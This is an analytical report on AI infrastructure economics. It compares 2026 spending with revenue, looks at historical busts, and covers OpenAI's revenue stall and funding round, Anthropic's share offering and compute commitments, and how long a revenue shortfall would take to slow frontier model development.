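One rebuttal was that chips are like railways, and the trains and passengers would come later. Cahn agreed that they would, but pointed out that the owner of the only track between two cities can set its own prices. But many companies rent out near-identical chips by the hour, so competition may push the price down towards the cost of running them. Unlike track, chips also lose value as better ones appear.

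In 2026 Cahn put the year's spending on AI infrastructure at $1.5 trillion, which means that the industry has to earn $3 trillion, according to StrictlyVC's *openai loses top exec fidji simo*. Set against the two leading developers' revenue, the gap looks like this:

| | Revenue required by Cahn's method | OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $200 billion | about $2 billion | 1% |
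| 2024 | $600 billion | about $7 billion | 1% |
| 2026 | $3 trillion | about $131 billion | 4% |

The gap between revenue and the requirement has grown about fourteenfold, from $198 billion to nearly $2.9 trillion. But revenue has grown more than four times as fast as the requirement, so it now covers a larger share. Both sceptics and optimists can therefore find support in these figures.

The $3 trillion is what customers would have to spend over the whole life of the assets bought in 2026, not in that year alone. Spread over five years, it would be $600 billion a year, and the two developers' current revenue would cover about a fifth of that. But Cahn described the original hole as one to fill "for each year of CapEx at today's levels". If the industry kept spending $1.5 trillion every year, customers would eventually have to spend the full $3 trillion every year.

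Other sceptics doubt that customers will gain enough from AI to pay for the compute. Bain (2025) estimated that computing companies would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to meet demand for AI, and that the world would fall $800 billion short even after reinvesting what AI saved. Quinn (2026) concluded in a Bain report, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, that higher productivity would not be enough to justify the investment, and that AI would have to create new sources of growth. The chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026), said AI has delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech".

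These arguments are mainly about whether investors will get their money back, not whether AI will keep improving. Cahn expects overbuilding to hurt investors most and to help start-ups by making computing cheap. A bust could therefore leave researchers with plenty of cheap chips for a year or two, while cloud companies cancelled orders for the next generation.

### The reply from the order books

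Cloud companies say customers have already signed up for the capacity. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted commercial revenue still to come at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier. 鲍's account of Amazon's call with analysts, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, reports that AWS had $578 billion in orders, at least double the total a year earlier. Together these come to about $1.26 trillion, more than three times the two companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026.

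Jassy also expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue within five to ten years. From its current run rate of $184 billion, that would take five years at 40% growth or ten years at about 18%. AWS grew 39% in the latest quarter, its fastest rate in nearly five years. It would have to sustain roughly that pace to reach a trillion dollars in five years, but could grow much more slowly and still get there in ten. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Jassy said customers take up new chips almost as fast as Amazon installs them.

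Orders are better evidence than forecasts, since a customer who signs a contract has something to lose. But some of the biggest customers are AI developers whose ability to pay depends on their own investors. OpenAI and Anthropic together were spending about $22 billion a quarter on compute, equal to a fifth of the combined revenue of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, although some of that spending went to other suppliers. A developer like OpenAI signs a ten-year contract because it expects to raise money and win customers, so the resulting growth in the cloud company's order book reflects the same expectations as the forecasts.

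Orders from banks, retailers and manufacturers are more reassuring, because those companies pay from their existing businesses. Amazon doesn't publish their share of the AWS order book, but it reported that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. It didn't give the dollar amounts, so outsiders can't tell how large that share is.

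### Who can wait until 2029?

Investors may wait years for free cash flow to recover. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, has noted that the four big spenders all predict a steep rise in free cash flow in 2028, according to StrictlyVC. The credit rating agency S&P, which also includes Oracle and SpaceX, expects the six companies' free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, as 王 reports.

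A company can wait longest for revenue when it spends money it already has, because nobody can demand that money back. Meta has over $82 billion of cash and marketable securities, enough to cover a shortfall like the third quarter's for nearly ten years, though it could use that up much sooner if spending rose as planned. Zuckerberg's control of the company also helps Meta wait, because he can ignore unhappy shareholders for longer than most chief executives can. The new class of shares would preserve that freedom.

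Investors who buy new shares are much less patient. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its results, their largest one-day drop since the company listed, partly because of disappointing advertising sales and even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Meta's shares fell 7% on the day after its results, and Amazon's fell by about the same in after-hours trading. The companies had already set out their plans, so any effect on spending will show up in later guidance. Falls like these make the next share sale more expensive, and Phillips argues that the boom now depends on "the continued kindness of capital markets".

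Alphabet's bondholders can't demand early repayment, and Alphabet can pay their interest from search advertising even if Gemini brings in no revenue. They are therefore fairly patient, at least until the bonds mature and Alphabet has to find new lenders. If a bond outlasts the chips it paid for, Alphabet also has to repay it from another source.

Private lenders to a single data centre have much less to fall back on, because they depend on one tenant's rent and on equipment that loses value quickly. Capital, rather than compute, is already the main bottleneck in the buildout, according to The Information's account of a panel with executives from the smaller cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. A gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, by the estimate of Nvidia's chief executive, and these companies have no advertising business to borrow against.

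Funding from suppliers is the hardest to classify. Nvidia and Amazon have reason to support a struggling customer, but a general fall in demand for AI would leave them with less to lend when the customer needed more. Investors often release their money in stages, which lets them stop if early returns disappoint.

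## What has happened when revenue fell short of expectations?

Investors have paid in advance for much of the frontier's compute, so the best evidence about their patience comes from times when results fell short of expectations. For each episode, this section covers what fell short, whether funding then fell, whether the supply of computing (or, in one case, of cable) fell with it, and whether technical progress slowed.

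Two earlier booms, one in AI and one in telecoms, ended in busts. Three scares in 2025 and early 2026 passed without a cut in spending. OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing in the autumn of 2026, which is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a revenue shortfall slows a frontier developer.

### The AI bust of the late 1980s

Commercial AI in the 1980s mostly meant expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. The best known, XCON, chose the parts for customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, which believed the program saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. By 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. Many bought Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used.

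Customers found that expert systems cost a lot to keep up to date and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Around 1987, ordinary workstations became fast enough to run the same programs as Lisp machines for much less money. The Lisp-machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within roughly a year. By the end of 1993, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired, according to the writer H. P. Newquist.

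Public funding shrank too. In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme that put an extra $1 billion into computing research over ten years, much of it aimed at machine intelligence. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought expert systems were little more than clever programming and sharply cut funding for AI projects. DARPA didn't depend on selling expert systems, so its researchers lost funding because of one official's view of the technology rather than lost sales.

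The supply of computing did not shrink. The general-purpose computers that replaced Lisp machines were cheaper and soon faster, so researchers with smaller grants could often run bigger experiments than before.

Expert-system research lost momentum, but work on other methods continued. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had popularised backpropagation, the procedure still used to train neural networks. By 1989 Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, had trained a network to read handwritten postcodes. This is only mildly reassuring today, because those experiments ran on a single workstation, while a frontier training run takes many thousands of chips. A cut like the one in 1987 would do far more damage to a method that improves partly through spending on compute.

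### Telecoms after 2000

In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable believing that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Doubling every hundred days multiplies traffic by about 12.5 in a year, so a company that built for the faster rate would have had about six times the capacity it needed after one year and about 40 times after two.

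Funding for American telecoms companies collapsed once their revenue failed to cover their debts, and they cut capital spending from roughly $120 billion in 2000 to under $60 billion in 2003. WorldCom, with more than $100 billion of assets, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, the largest American bankruptcy until then. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that traced the sector's rapid rise in spending and the many failures that followed.

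The cable stayed in the ground, though by common estimates less than 5% of it was carrying any traffic in 2002. Global Crossing, which had laid fibre under the oceans, went bankrupt with $12.4 billion of debt, and the Singaporean company ST Telemedia bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. An owner who paid that little can sell capacity cheaply and still make money. Croucher notes that demand eventually caught up with the networks, though many of the companies that built them did not survive.

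Engineers kept finding ways to send more data down each strand of fibre, which is part of the reason so much of it sat idle. But long-term research shrank at Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, as the company went from more than 100,000 employees to about 35,000 in a few years, partly by selling businesses.

AI chips would be less useful to later buyers than fibre, because the chips go out of date within about five years. The data-centre buildings and power connections would last longer, but buyers would have to fill the buildings with new chips.

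### Scares that didn't slow spending

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at about $5.6 million of chip time, and investors wondered whether frontier AI needed so many chips. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day and the company lost almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company. The shares fell because investors briefly lost confidence in forecasts of chip demand, not because revenue had fallen short.

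Over the next two weeks, Alphabet announced $75 billion of capital spending for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both far more than they spent in 2024. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round at the end of March.

Investors were also alarmed by reports that Microsoft was giving up data centre capacity. In February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data centres. In March they added that it had abandoned projects totalling about 2 gigawatts, as much power as OpenAI was using at the end of the year. The analysts thought Microsoft had decided against supporting some of OpenAI's additional training, and that Google and Meta had taken over part of the capacity it gave up.

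Microsoft still spent more than the $80 billion it had planned for the financial year to June 2025. By that autumn it was telling investors it couldn't meet all the demand for its cloud services. The cancelled leases were evidence of where Microsoft wanted its computing and for whom, but they were a poor guide to how much the industry would build.

According to their quarterly accounts, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $80 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and $77 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Their spending then rose to $96 billion and $113 billion in the next two quarters. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, but a one-quarter dip of 3% in spending is far too small to explain the slowdown.

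The last of these scares came from OpenAI's long-term compute target. In November 2025 Sam Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that its target was about $600 billion by 2030, which it presented as a more moderate plan, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The two sums cover different periods, so the cut was smaller than it looked, but it came when ChatGPT's audience was growing more slowly than OpenAI had hoped.

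Within five months, OpenAI had raised the target again. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, 43% above the February figure. Stan cautions that "compute" and "compute and infrastructure" may not be the same category. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives about $750 billion for the computing agreements alone. OpenAI also expects its cash use to rise, from $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $41 billion over the other three quarters combined.

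None of these scares followed a serious miss in a leading developer's sales. They show that AI share prices can fall and press coverage can sour without spending falling too, but they are little evidence of what happens when revenue from customers stops growing.

### OpenAI's revenue stops growing

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini summarises. Those figures imply planned annualised revenue of about $62.5 billion and a shortfall of about $1 billion a month.

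OpenAI's revenue stalled suddenly after growing by half between the second and third quarters. The company told Forlini that its enterprise run rate doubled in the third. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), people inside the company blame the stall on customers who haven't raised their spending. Earlier in the year, frontier revenue had grown more from higher spending per customer than from new customers.

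The *Journal*'s sources blamed the weak sales at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was impressed by how well it operates a computer. Google's Neon model, released in late November, was also winning users. The weak sales therefore probably began with a disappointing product and strong rivals. This was a break in the loop between revenue and compute, but it started on the capability side and at one company.

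The shortfall looks much larger in the run rate than in annual revenue. OpenAI told investors to expect about $35 billion of revenue for 2026, which 杨 reports is 16% more than it had previously forecast. That is within 3% of the newer forecast of about $36 billion in the July presentation. The run rate can still be 20% behind plan by the end of November, because two flat months at the end of a year have little effect on the annual total.

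The stall also won't show in fourth-quarter accounts. A run rate of $50 billion brings in $12.5 billion a quarter, and OpenAI expects almost $13 billion, up from $10 billion in the third quarter, which would look like healthy growth of nearly 30%. If the run rate stayed flat into 2027, quarterly revenue growth would fall close to zero in the spring.

The damage is easier to see in the forecast for 2027. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Suppose the run rate grows by a steady percentage each month:

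| Run rate at the start of 2027 | Monthly growth needed for $105 billion of revenue | Run rate at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| $62.5 billion (the plan) | about 8% | about $165 billion |
| $50 billion (if flat through December) | about 12% | about $190 billion |

OpenAI's run rate grew by roughly 10% a month on average from the end of 2025 to September 2026. Without two flat months, OpenAI could have met the forecast even if its growth had slowed. It now has to grow faster than that average to meet it.

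### A funding round that shrank

In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and at the end of the month it cut the fundraising target to about $20 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By the start of December it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit the rest (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

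This was unusual for OpenAI, which had rarely struggled to raise more than it asked for since ChatGPT came out. An adviser to wealthy investors told the *Financial Times* that none of their clients wanted to take part. There had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing shareholders. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors complained that they could see little of the company's finances and that it was using up cash too fast.

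In October, OpenAI's run rate appeared to drop from $70 billion to $50 billion because of an accounting switch from a gross figure to a net one. *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (Euronews, 2026) called this a revenue scare. The switch gave investors who had heard the larger number first a reason to trust the next one less.

The order of events makes it hard to blame flat revenue for the round's failure. OpenAI cut its valuation and its target in October, when the run rate had been flat for only a few weeks, and some investors reduced their commitments because AI shares were falling. The round was already in trouble when the public learned on December 4 that revenue had stalled through November, though some investors may have seen the monthly figures earlier.

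The largest backers are likely to be from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity there. A government that wants data centres in its country may care less about a quarter of flat revenue than a venture fund does. Other sources of funding look less promising. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and two investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves.

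### Cash, burn and the size of the gap

A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told *Fortune* that the company has $130 billion in reserves, and 杨 gives a compatible figure of more than $100 billion at the end of the third quarter. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, and $40 billion more in 2027. At the 2027 rate, $130 billion would last more than three years.

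OpenAI is still $19 billion short of its original funding target, a gap of less than half the cash it burns in a year. It could abandon the round now and still pay its bills through 2027 if its revenue forecast held.

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the 2026 burn $20 billion, or roughly 80%, above the $25 billion OpenAI had forecast in February. Weak sales can't explain the overshoot. A shortfall of $1 billion a month could add at most $3 billion to the burn in the fourth quarter, and revenue for the whole year came in about $5 billion above the earlier forecast. If the earlier revenue and cash forecasts date from about the same time, OpenAI spent about $25 billion more than it had planned.

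Most of the extra money went to computing contracts and hardware development, including a custom AI chip and a consumer device. Some of that spending has nothing to do with training the next model. Still, a company that raises its spending by this much in the second half of a year is not yet behaving as though revenue constrains it.

OpenAI's plans for 2027 are even more ambitious. Its total cash spending, measured roughly as revenue plus burn, would rise about 80%, from $80 billion in 2026 ($35 billion of revenue plus $45 billion of burn) to $145 billion in 2027. OpenAI expects revenue growth to cover the entire increase. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, it would be $35 billion below plan, and OpenAI would have to find that money elsewhere or spend less.

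OpenAI has $130 billion in the bank but is pressing hard for another $20 billion because of its longer-run cash needs. In July it projected a total burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting this year's $45 billion and the $130 billion of reserves leaves about $100 billion for investors and lenders to provide. That assumes that revenue reaches $350 billion in 2030, ten times the 2026 figure, and that the 2026 overshoot is offset in later years.

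Partners also carry part of the cost. The July projection lowered the expected burn from May's figure of about $305 billion even as OpenAI's compute target rose, which Stan says is possible because partners finance much of the building. OpenAI's cash is therefore a misleading measure of its safety, since a partner that lost confidence could stop building capacity that OpenAI's plans depend on.

### What the share prices mean

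AI shares fell repeatedly that autumn, and OpenAI's revenue was not the only reason. The technology-heavy Nasdaq closed at a record on October 6 and had lost 7.8% by October 30. An index of chip makers fell as much as 11.2% during trading on November 5. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, links that drop to the elections two days earlier, when voters rejected data centres by wide margins.

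Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that UBS analysts thought construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity they expected the US to add in 2028. Voters can also limit compute, and a fall in share prices alone wouldn't show whether voters or weak sales had caused it.

The Nasdaq then fell 10% in the week of November 16, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and companies in the index lost over $4 trillion of market value. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a personal scandal (the board reinstated him the following Monday), and interest rates were high and rising. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion that week, more than double that of a year earlier, but its shares still fell 23%.

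A fall in a company's market value makes its next share sale more expensive and can also frighten lenders. The price of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents computing to AI developers and has borrowed heavily, reached a record on November 5. A change in market sentiment affects a company like that sooner than it affects Microsoft.

On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and CoreWeave's fell 12%, but Anthropic's hardly moved. Investors seem to have seen the news as a problem for OpenAI and its suppliers, since a general weakening of demand for frontier AI should have hurt Anthropic too. The evidence is weak because Nvidia's chief executive had faced a hostile Senate hearing the day before, which may have contributed to the fall in Nvidia's shares.

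Suppliers are becoming more careful. Nvidia, which has invested in its customers and backed loans for their data centres, now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about such support, Croucher reports. In early December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, after a shortage earlier in the year. If that continues, a developer with cash would get more computing for each dollar, which would partly offset any budget cut. Cloud companies would also have a reason to order fewer chips for 2028.

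### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion on November 18. The price of $83 per share values the company at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the proceeds as $79.4 billion, probably after subtracting the underwriters' fees. Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price, bringing the total to about $107 billion. The underwriters have an option to sell more shares, which could raise the total further.

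Whether the sale went well depends on which expectation it is compared with. Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. It ended up selling more shares at a higher price. But investors had earlier talked of a $2 trillion valuation. The first trade, at $111.50, briefly valued Anthropic at that level, but the price fell to around $95 the same afternoon.

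Later reports of the share price are inconsistent. Dina, citing the *Financial Times*, wrote on December 2 that Anthropic was worth $1.4 trillion, slightly less than at the offering. On December 4, Forlini reported that the shares were trading 45% above the offer price, which would make the company worth almost $2.2 trillion. Such a large rise in two days would have been news, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

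| | OpenAI's private round | Anthropic's public offering |
|---|---|---|
| First sought | $30 billion | $58–64 billion |
| Raised by early December | about $11 billion | $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion agreed with partners |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion, down from at least $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $50 billion, flat for two months | $81 billion, up 25% in three months |
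| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

On Anthropic's accounting method, OpenAI's annualised revenue would be about $70 billion, so OpenAI was asking investors to pay about 18 times its annualised sales, compared with about 18.5 times for Anthropic. Anthropic was still growing and had a positive cash flow of $2.6 billion in the third quarter, while OpenAI had stopped growing and was losing more than its quarterly revenue. OpenAI's valuation was 17% below Anthropic's, and an investor in both told the *Financial Times* that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

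### Did the money leave or move?

OpenAI and Anthropic together raised about as much as they had sought, which suggests that investment shifted from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI wanted $30 billion in September, and Anthropic's original offer would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of its price range, for a total of $91 billion. By early December, OpenAI had raised about $11 billion and Anthropic about $81 billion, for a total of $92 billion, excluding Anthropic's partners.

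OpenAI wanted to close its funding round before Anthropic went public because the two companies draw on similar investors. One investor in both told the *Financial Times*, "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI."

The match between the totals is partly coincidence. A fund that can hold only listed shares could buy Anthropic in November but could not have joined OpenAI's round, so some of Anthropic's $81 billion was not money that OpenAI had lost. Some investors pulled back from OpenAI because AI shares were falling, and they may have put their money somewhere other than Anthropic. Anthropic might also have raised more in a calmer market.

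It is harder to say where OpenAI's missing customers went. Some coders preferred Anthropic's model to GPT-6.2, and developers were trying new models from Google and Amazon. But Anthropic's growth had slowed well before November, from a very fast pace in the spring to 25% over the three months to October. If all the missing customers had switched to Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue growth should have sped up in November, but the company hasn't yet published a figure for that month. The market could have slowed while customers also moved between rivals.

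A shift of capital to Anthropic may not harm frontier progress overall. Anthropic spends heavily on research compute, and $107 billion is more than five times what OpenAI failed to raise. Progress would suffer more if the two companies' research were too different for one to replace the other's, or if Anthropic couldn't find chips to buy. Unsold servers make a chip shortage less likely than it was in the summer.

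### Research in the same months

OpenAI's revenue stalled during one of the most productive periods in the company's history, and its research didn't appear short of resources. In October it published a proof, found by its models, of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians had been trying to solve since 1991. In November it published pretraining loss figures that showed faster improvement in 2026 than in earlier years.

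These results can't show that the shortfall did no harm, because OpenAI had paid for the chips used to produce them long before October, with money it raised when investors were keen. GPT-6.2's poor reception isn't evidence of harm either, since lost sales in October and November can't have reduced the budget of a model that OpenAI had already trained.

By early December, OpenAI fitted the pattern in which reserves cover the gap, because sales were weak against the plan, spending was still rising, and research continued. But that covers only about nine weeks, and cuts could still come later. The telecoms companies were still spending heavily in 2000, months after their shares began to fall, and made their deepest cuts in 2002. The first useful evidence of a cutback would be a delayed or cancelled computing contract, or a 2027 budget smaller than the $145 billion that OpenAI's forecasts imply.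 OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, which will require it to publish quarterly accounts. Those should show whether it spent less on research after September 2026.

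## How long would a revenue shortfall take to slow a frontier developer?

If OpenAI's revenue stayed flat from October 2026, this would probably not affect its models before the middle of 2028. A frontier developer orders computing capacity long before using it, so a bad quarter mostly affects what it buys for later years. Savings and signed contracts can lengthen the delay, but the contracts also make the eventual financial strain worse.

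### From weak sales to a weaker model

A shortfall would have little effect on the models closest to release, because the developer has already run the experiments and committed the chips. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Developers now release new models every few months, so the gap between training and release is probably shorter today.

A revenue shortfall might speed up research at first, because researchers could use chips that customers had left idle. Managers might take a quarter or two to decide that the shortfall was lasting, and they would then cut the most flexible computing, such as Anthropic's expensive short-notice rentals. Some larger deals are flexible too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month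 until May 2029, but that either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. A developer that lost a fifth of its usage could drop capacity like this within months without reducing the chips its researchers use.

Cuts to later capacity take much longer to matter. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). A rough timetable would be:

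- 3 to 6 months for managers to accept that sales have changed
- 12 to 18 months until the chips they decided not to order would have arrived
- about 6 months to train and release a model on those chips

That adds up to 21 to 30 months. If revenue stalled in October 2026, the first weaker model would appear between summer 2028 and spring 2029. OpenAI may order on a different timetable from Anthropic, and the estimates for managers and for training are guesses.

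OpenAI's reserves would cover more than three years of cash use at the rate it plans for 2027. A developer with no savings would have to cut spending much sooner.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In the version of its share prospectus filed on October 26, Anthropic left blank the total amount of computing it had agreed to buy. Reporters added up the contracts in different ways, which led to confusing headlines.

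| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | October 26 | Computing purchases from cloud companies |
| $542–567 billion | October 26 | $417 billion of computing contracts, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of further capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | October 26 | Computing purchases plus leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | Purchases and leases, including leases that had not begun |
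| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same count, updated |

The $475 billion comes from Kahn, who reports that Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft account for at least $389.9 billion of it. Their contracts, worth $110.0 billion, $114.5 billion, $120.5 billion and $44.9 billion, add up to exactly that amount. Smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda make up the rest. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also counts capacity that Anthropic expects to use later but left out of its table of obligations.

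Most of the jump to $900.9 billion comes from fuller counting, because Anthropic did not sign $150 billion of new contracts in two weeks. Global Data Center Hub found $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of unstarted leases at the end of June, plus about $245 billion of obligations from deals that Anthropic made or amended later. These total about $832 billion, close to the $800 billion that Mowshowitz estimated in October, but the sum is rough because the categories overlap. Newer contracts probably explain part of the remaining $69 billion. Rijo notes that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google's cloud business alone rose by $6.8 billion between the October filing and the first amendment.

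EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about $105 billion of purchase commitments and unstarted leases, between 11 and 12 times its annualised revenue. By the autumn of 2026, both commitments and revenue had grown roughly ninefold, and the ratio was still about 11. Anthropic seems to have made new commitments broadly in proportion to its sales. If it continues to do so, weak sales would reduce the number of new contracts long before they reduced the supply of chips.

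Some of the spending commitments are much firmer than others. According to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, if Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can leave the Microsoft contract for a similar reason, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. The SpaceX deal is far looser because it has a 90-day exit, but the terms Bloomberg reported cover only the May agreement, and Anthropic has since signed more deals with SpaceX.

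At the end of September, the revenue still to come under Anthropic's signed customer contracts was only a fifth of what the company owed over the following year.

### How long could Anthropic keep paying?

Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments on September 30. Anthropic (2026) announced that its November share sale had brought in about $91.6 billion, after the underwriters used their full option to sell extra shares. It also announced that seven chip and cloud companies had paid another $26.0 billion. These amounts total about $250 billion before fees.

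Suppose Anthropic honours every computing contract, buys no other computing and raises no more money. In the third quarter of 2026, its non-compute costs, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, ran at about $18 billion a year. The contracts cost $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, then an average of $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

| Annual revenue from October 2026 | Cash shortfall to September 2027 | Shortfall per year after that | Savings run out |
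|---|---|---|---|
| $81 billion (flat) | $8 billion | $54 billion | Not before 2031 |
| $61 billion (down a quarter) | $28 billion | $74 billion | Autumn 2030 |
| $41 billion (down half) | $48 billion | $95 billion | Late 2029 |

Even if its revenue halved and did not recover, Anthropic could pay its bills for about three years, while its compute spending tripled from the third quarter's rate of $39 billion a year. The company would be in serious trouble, but its researchers would probably have far more compute in 2028 than in 2026.

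If revenue fell to $41 billion and other costs stayed at $18 billion, a developer without contracts could cut its compute spending by two-fifths, to about $23 billion, and keep its savings intact. Its research would slow almost immediately, but it would owe nothing later. Anthropic would avoid that early cut but reach late 2029 with no savings. It would still owe another year of heavy payments before the end of 2030, and about $449 billion from 2031 onwards.

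Anthropic would come under financial pressure before its money ran out. Lenders and shareholders can make the same calculation, so the company would struggle to raise money well before 2029. Managers would conserve cash by cutting spending not committed by contract, mostly on staff, new experiments and orders for the next generation of chips.

Anthropic could avoid a shortfall without spectacular growth. Revenue of about $135 billion a year, two-thirds more than the October run rate, would cover the average contract payments and its other costs at today's level. Anthropic would reach that in about seven months if revenue kept growing at its July to October pace. However, its staff and other costs will rise, and the contract payments will probably be above average towards 2030.

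Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that Anthropic must order its computing years ahead, when it can only guess at the sales that will follow, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Too little capacity would send customers to competitors, and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Amodei said this before Anthropic had made most of the $900.9 billion in commitments, so his remark is weak evidence about the present contracts.

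If sales disappointed, Anthropic could delay some of its spending on chips, because it commits to buildings first. In the dedicated data centres that partners run for it, it aims "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Accelerators are AI chips, which are usually the most expensive part of a data centre. Anthropic would still owe money for the buildings and their electricity. Some of its power and data centre arrangements last 20 years and require it to cover fuel costs without a limit, while its chip leases from Broadcom last five years.

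### Investors who want to see results first

Compute growth could also slow without any shortfall, if investors waited for returns before paying for more. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that they would, and that compute growth was therefore likely to slow soon. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what the resulting model would earn. Investors would rather fund a tenfold increase and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next one. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

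Each step also takes longer than the one before, because larger purchases depend on things that nobody has built yet. Epoch AI estimates these lead times:

| What the developer has to wait for | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
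| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

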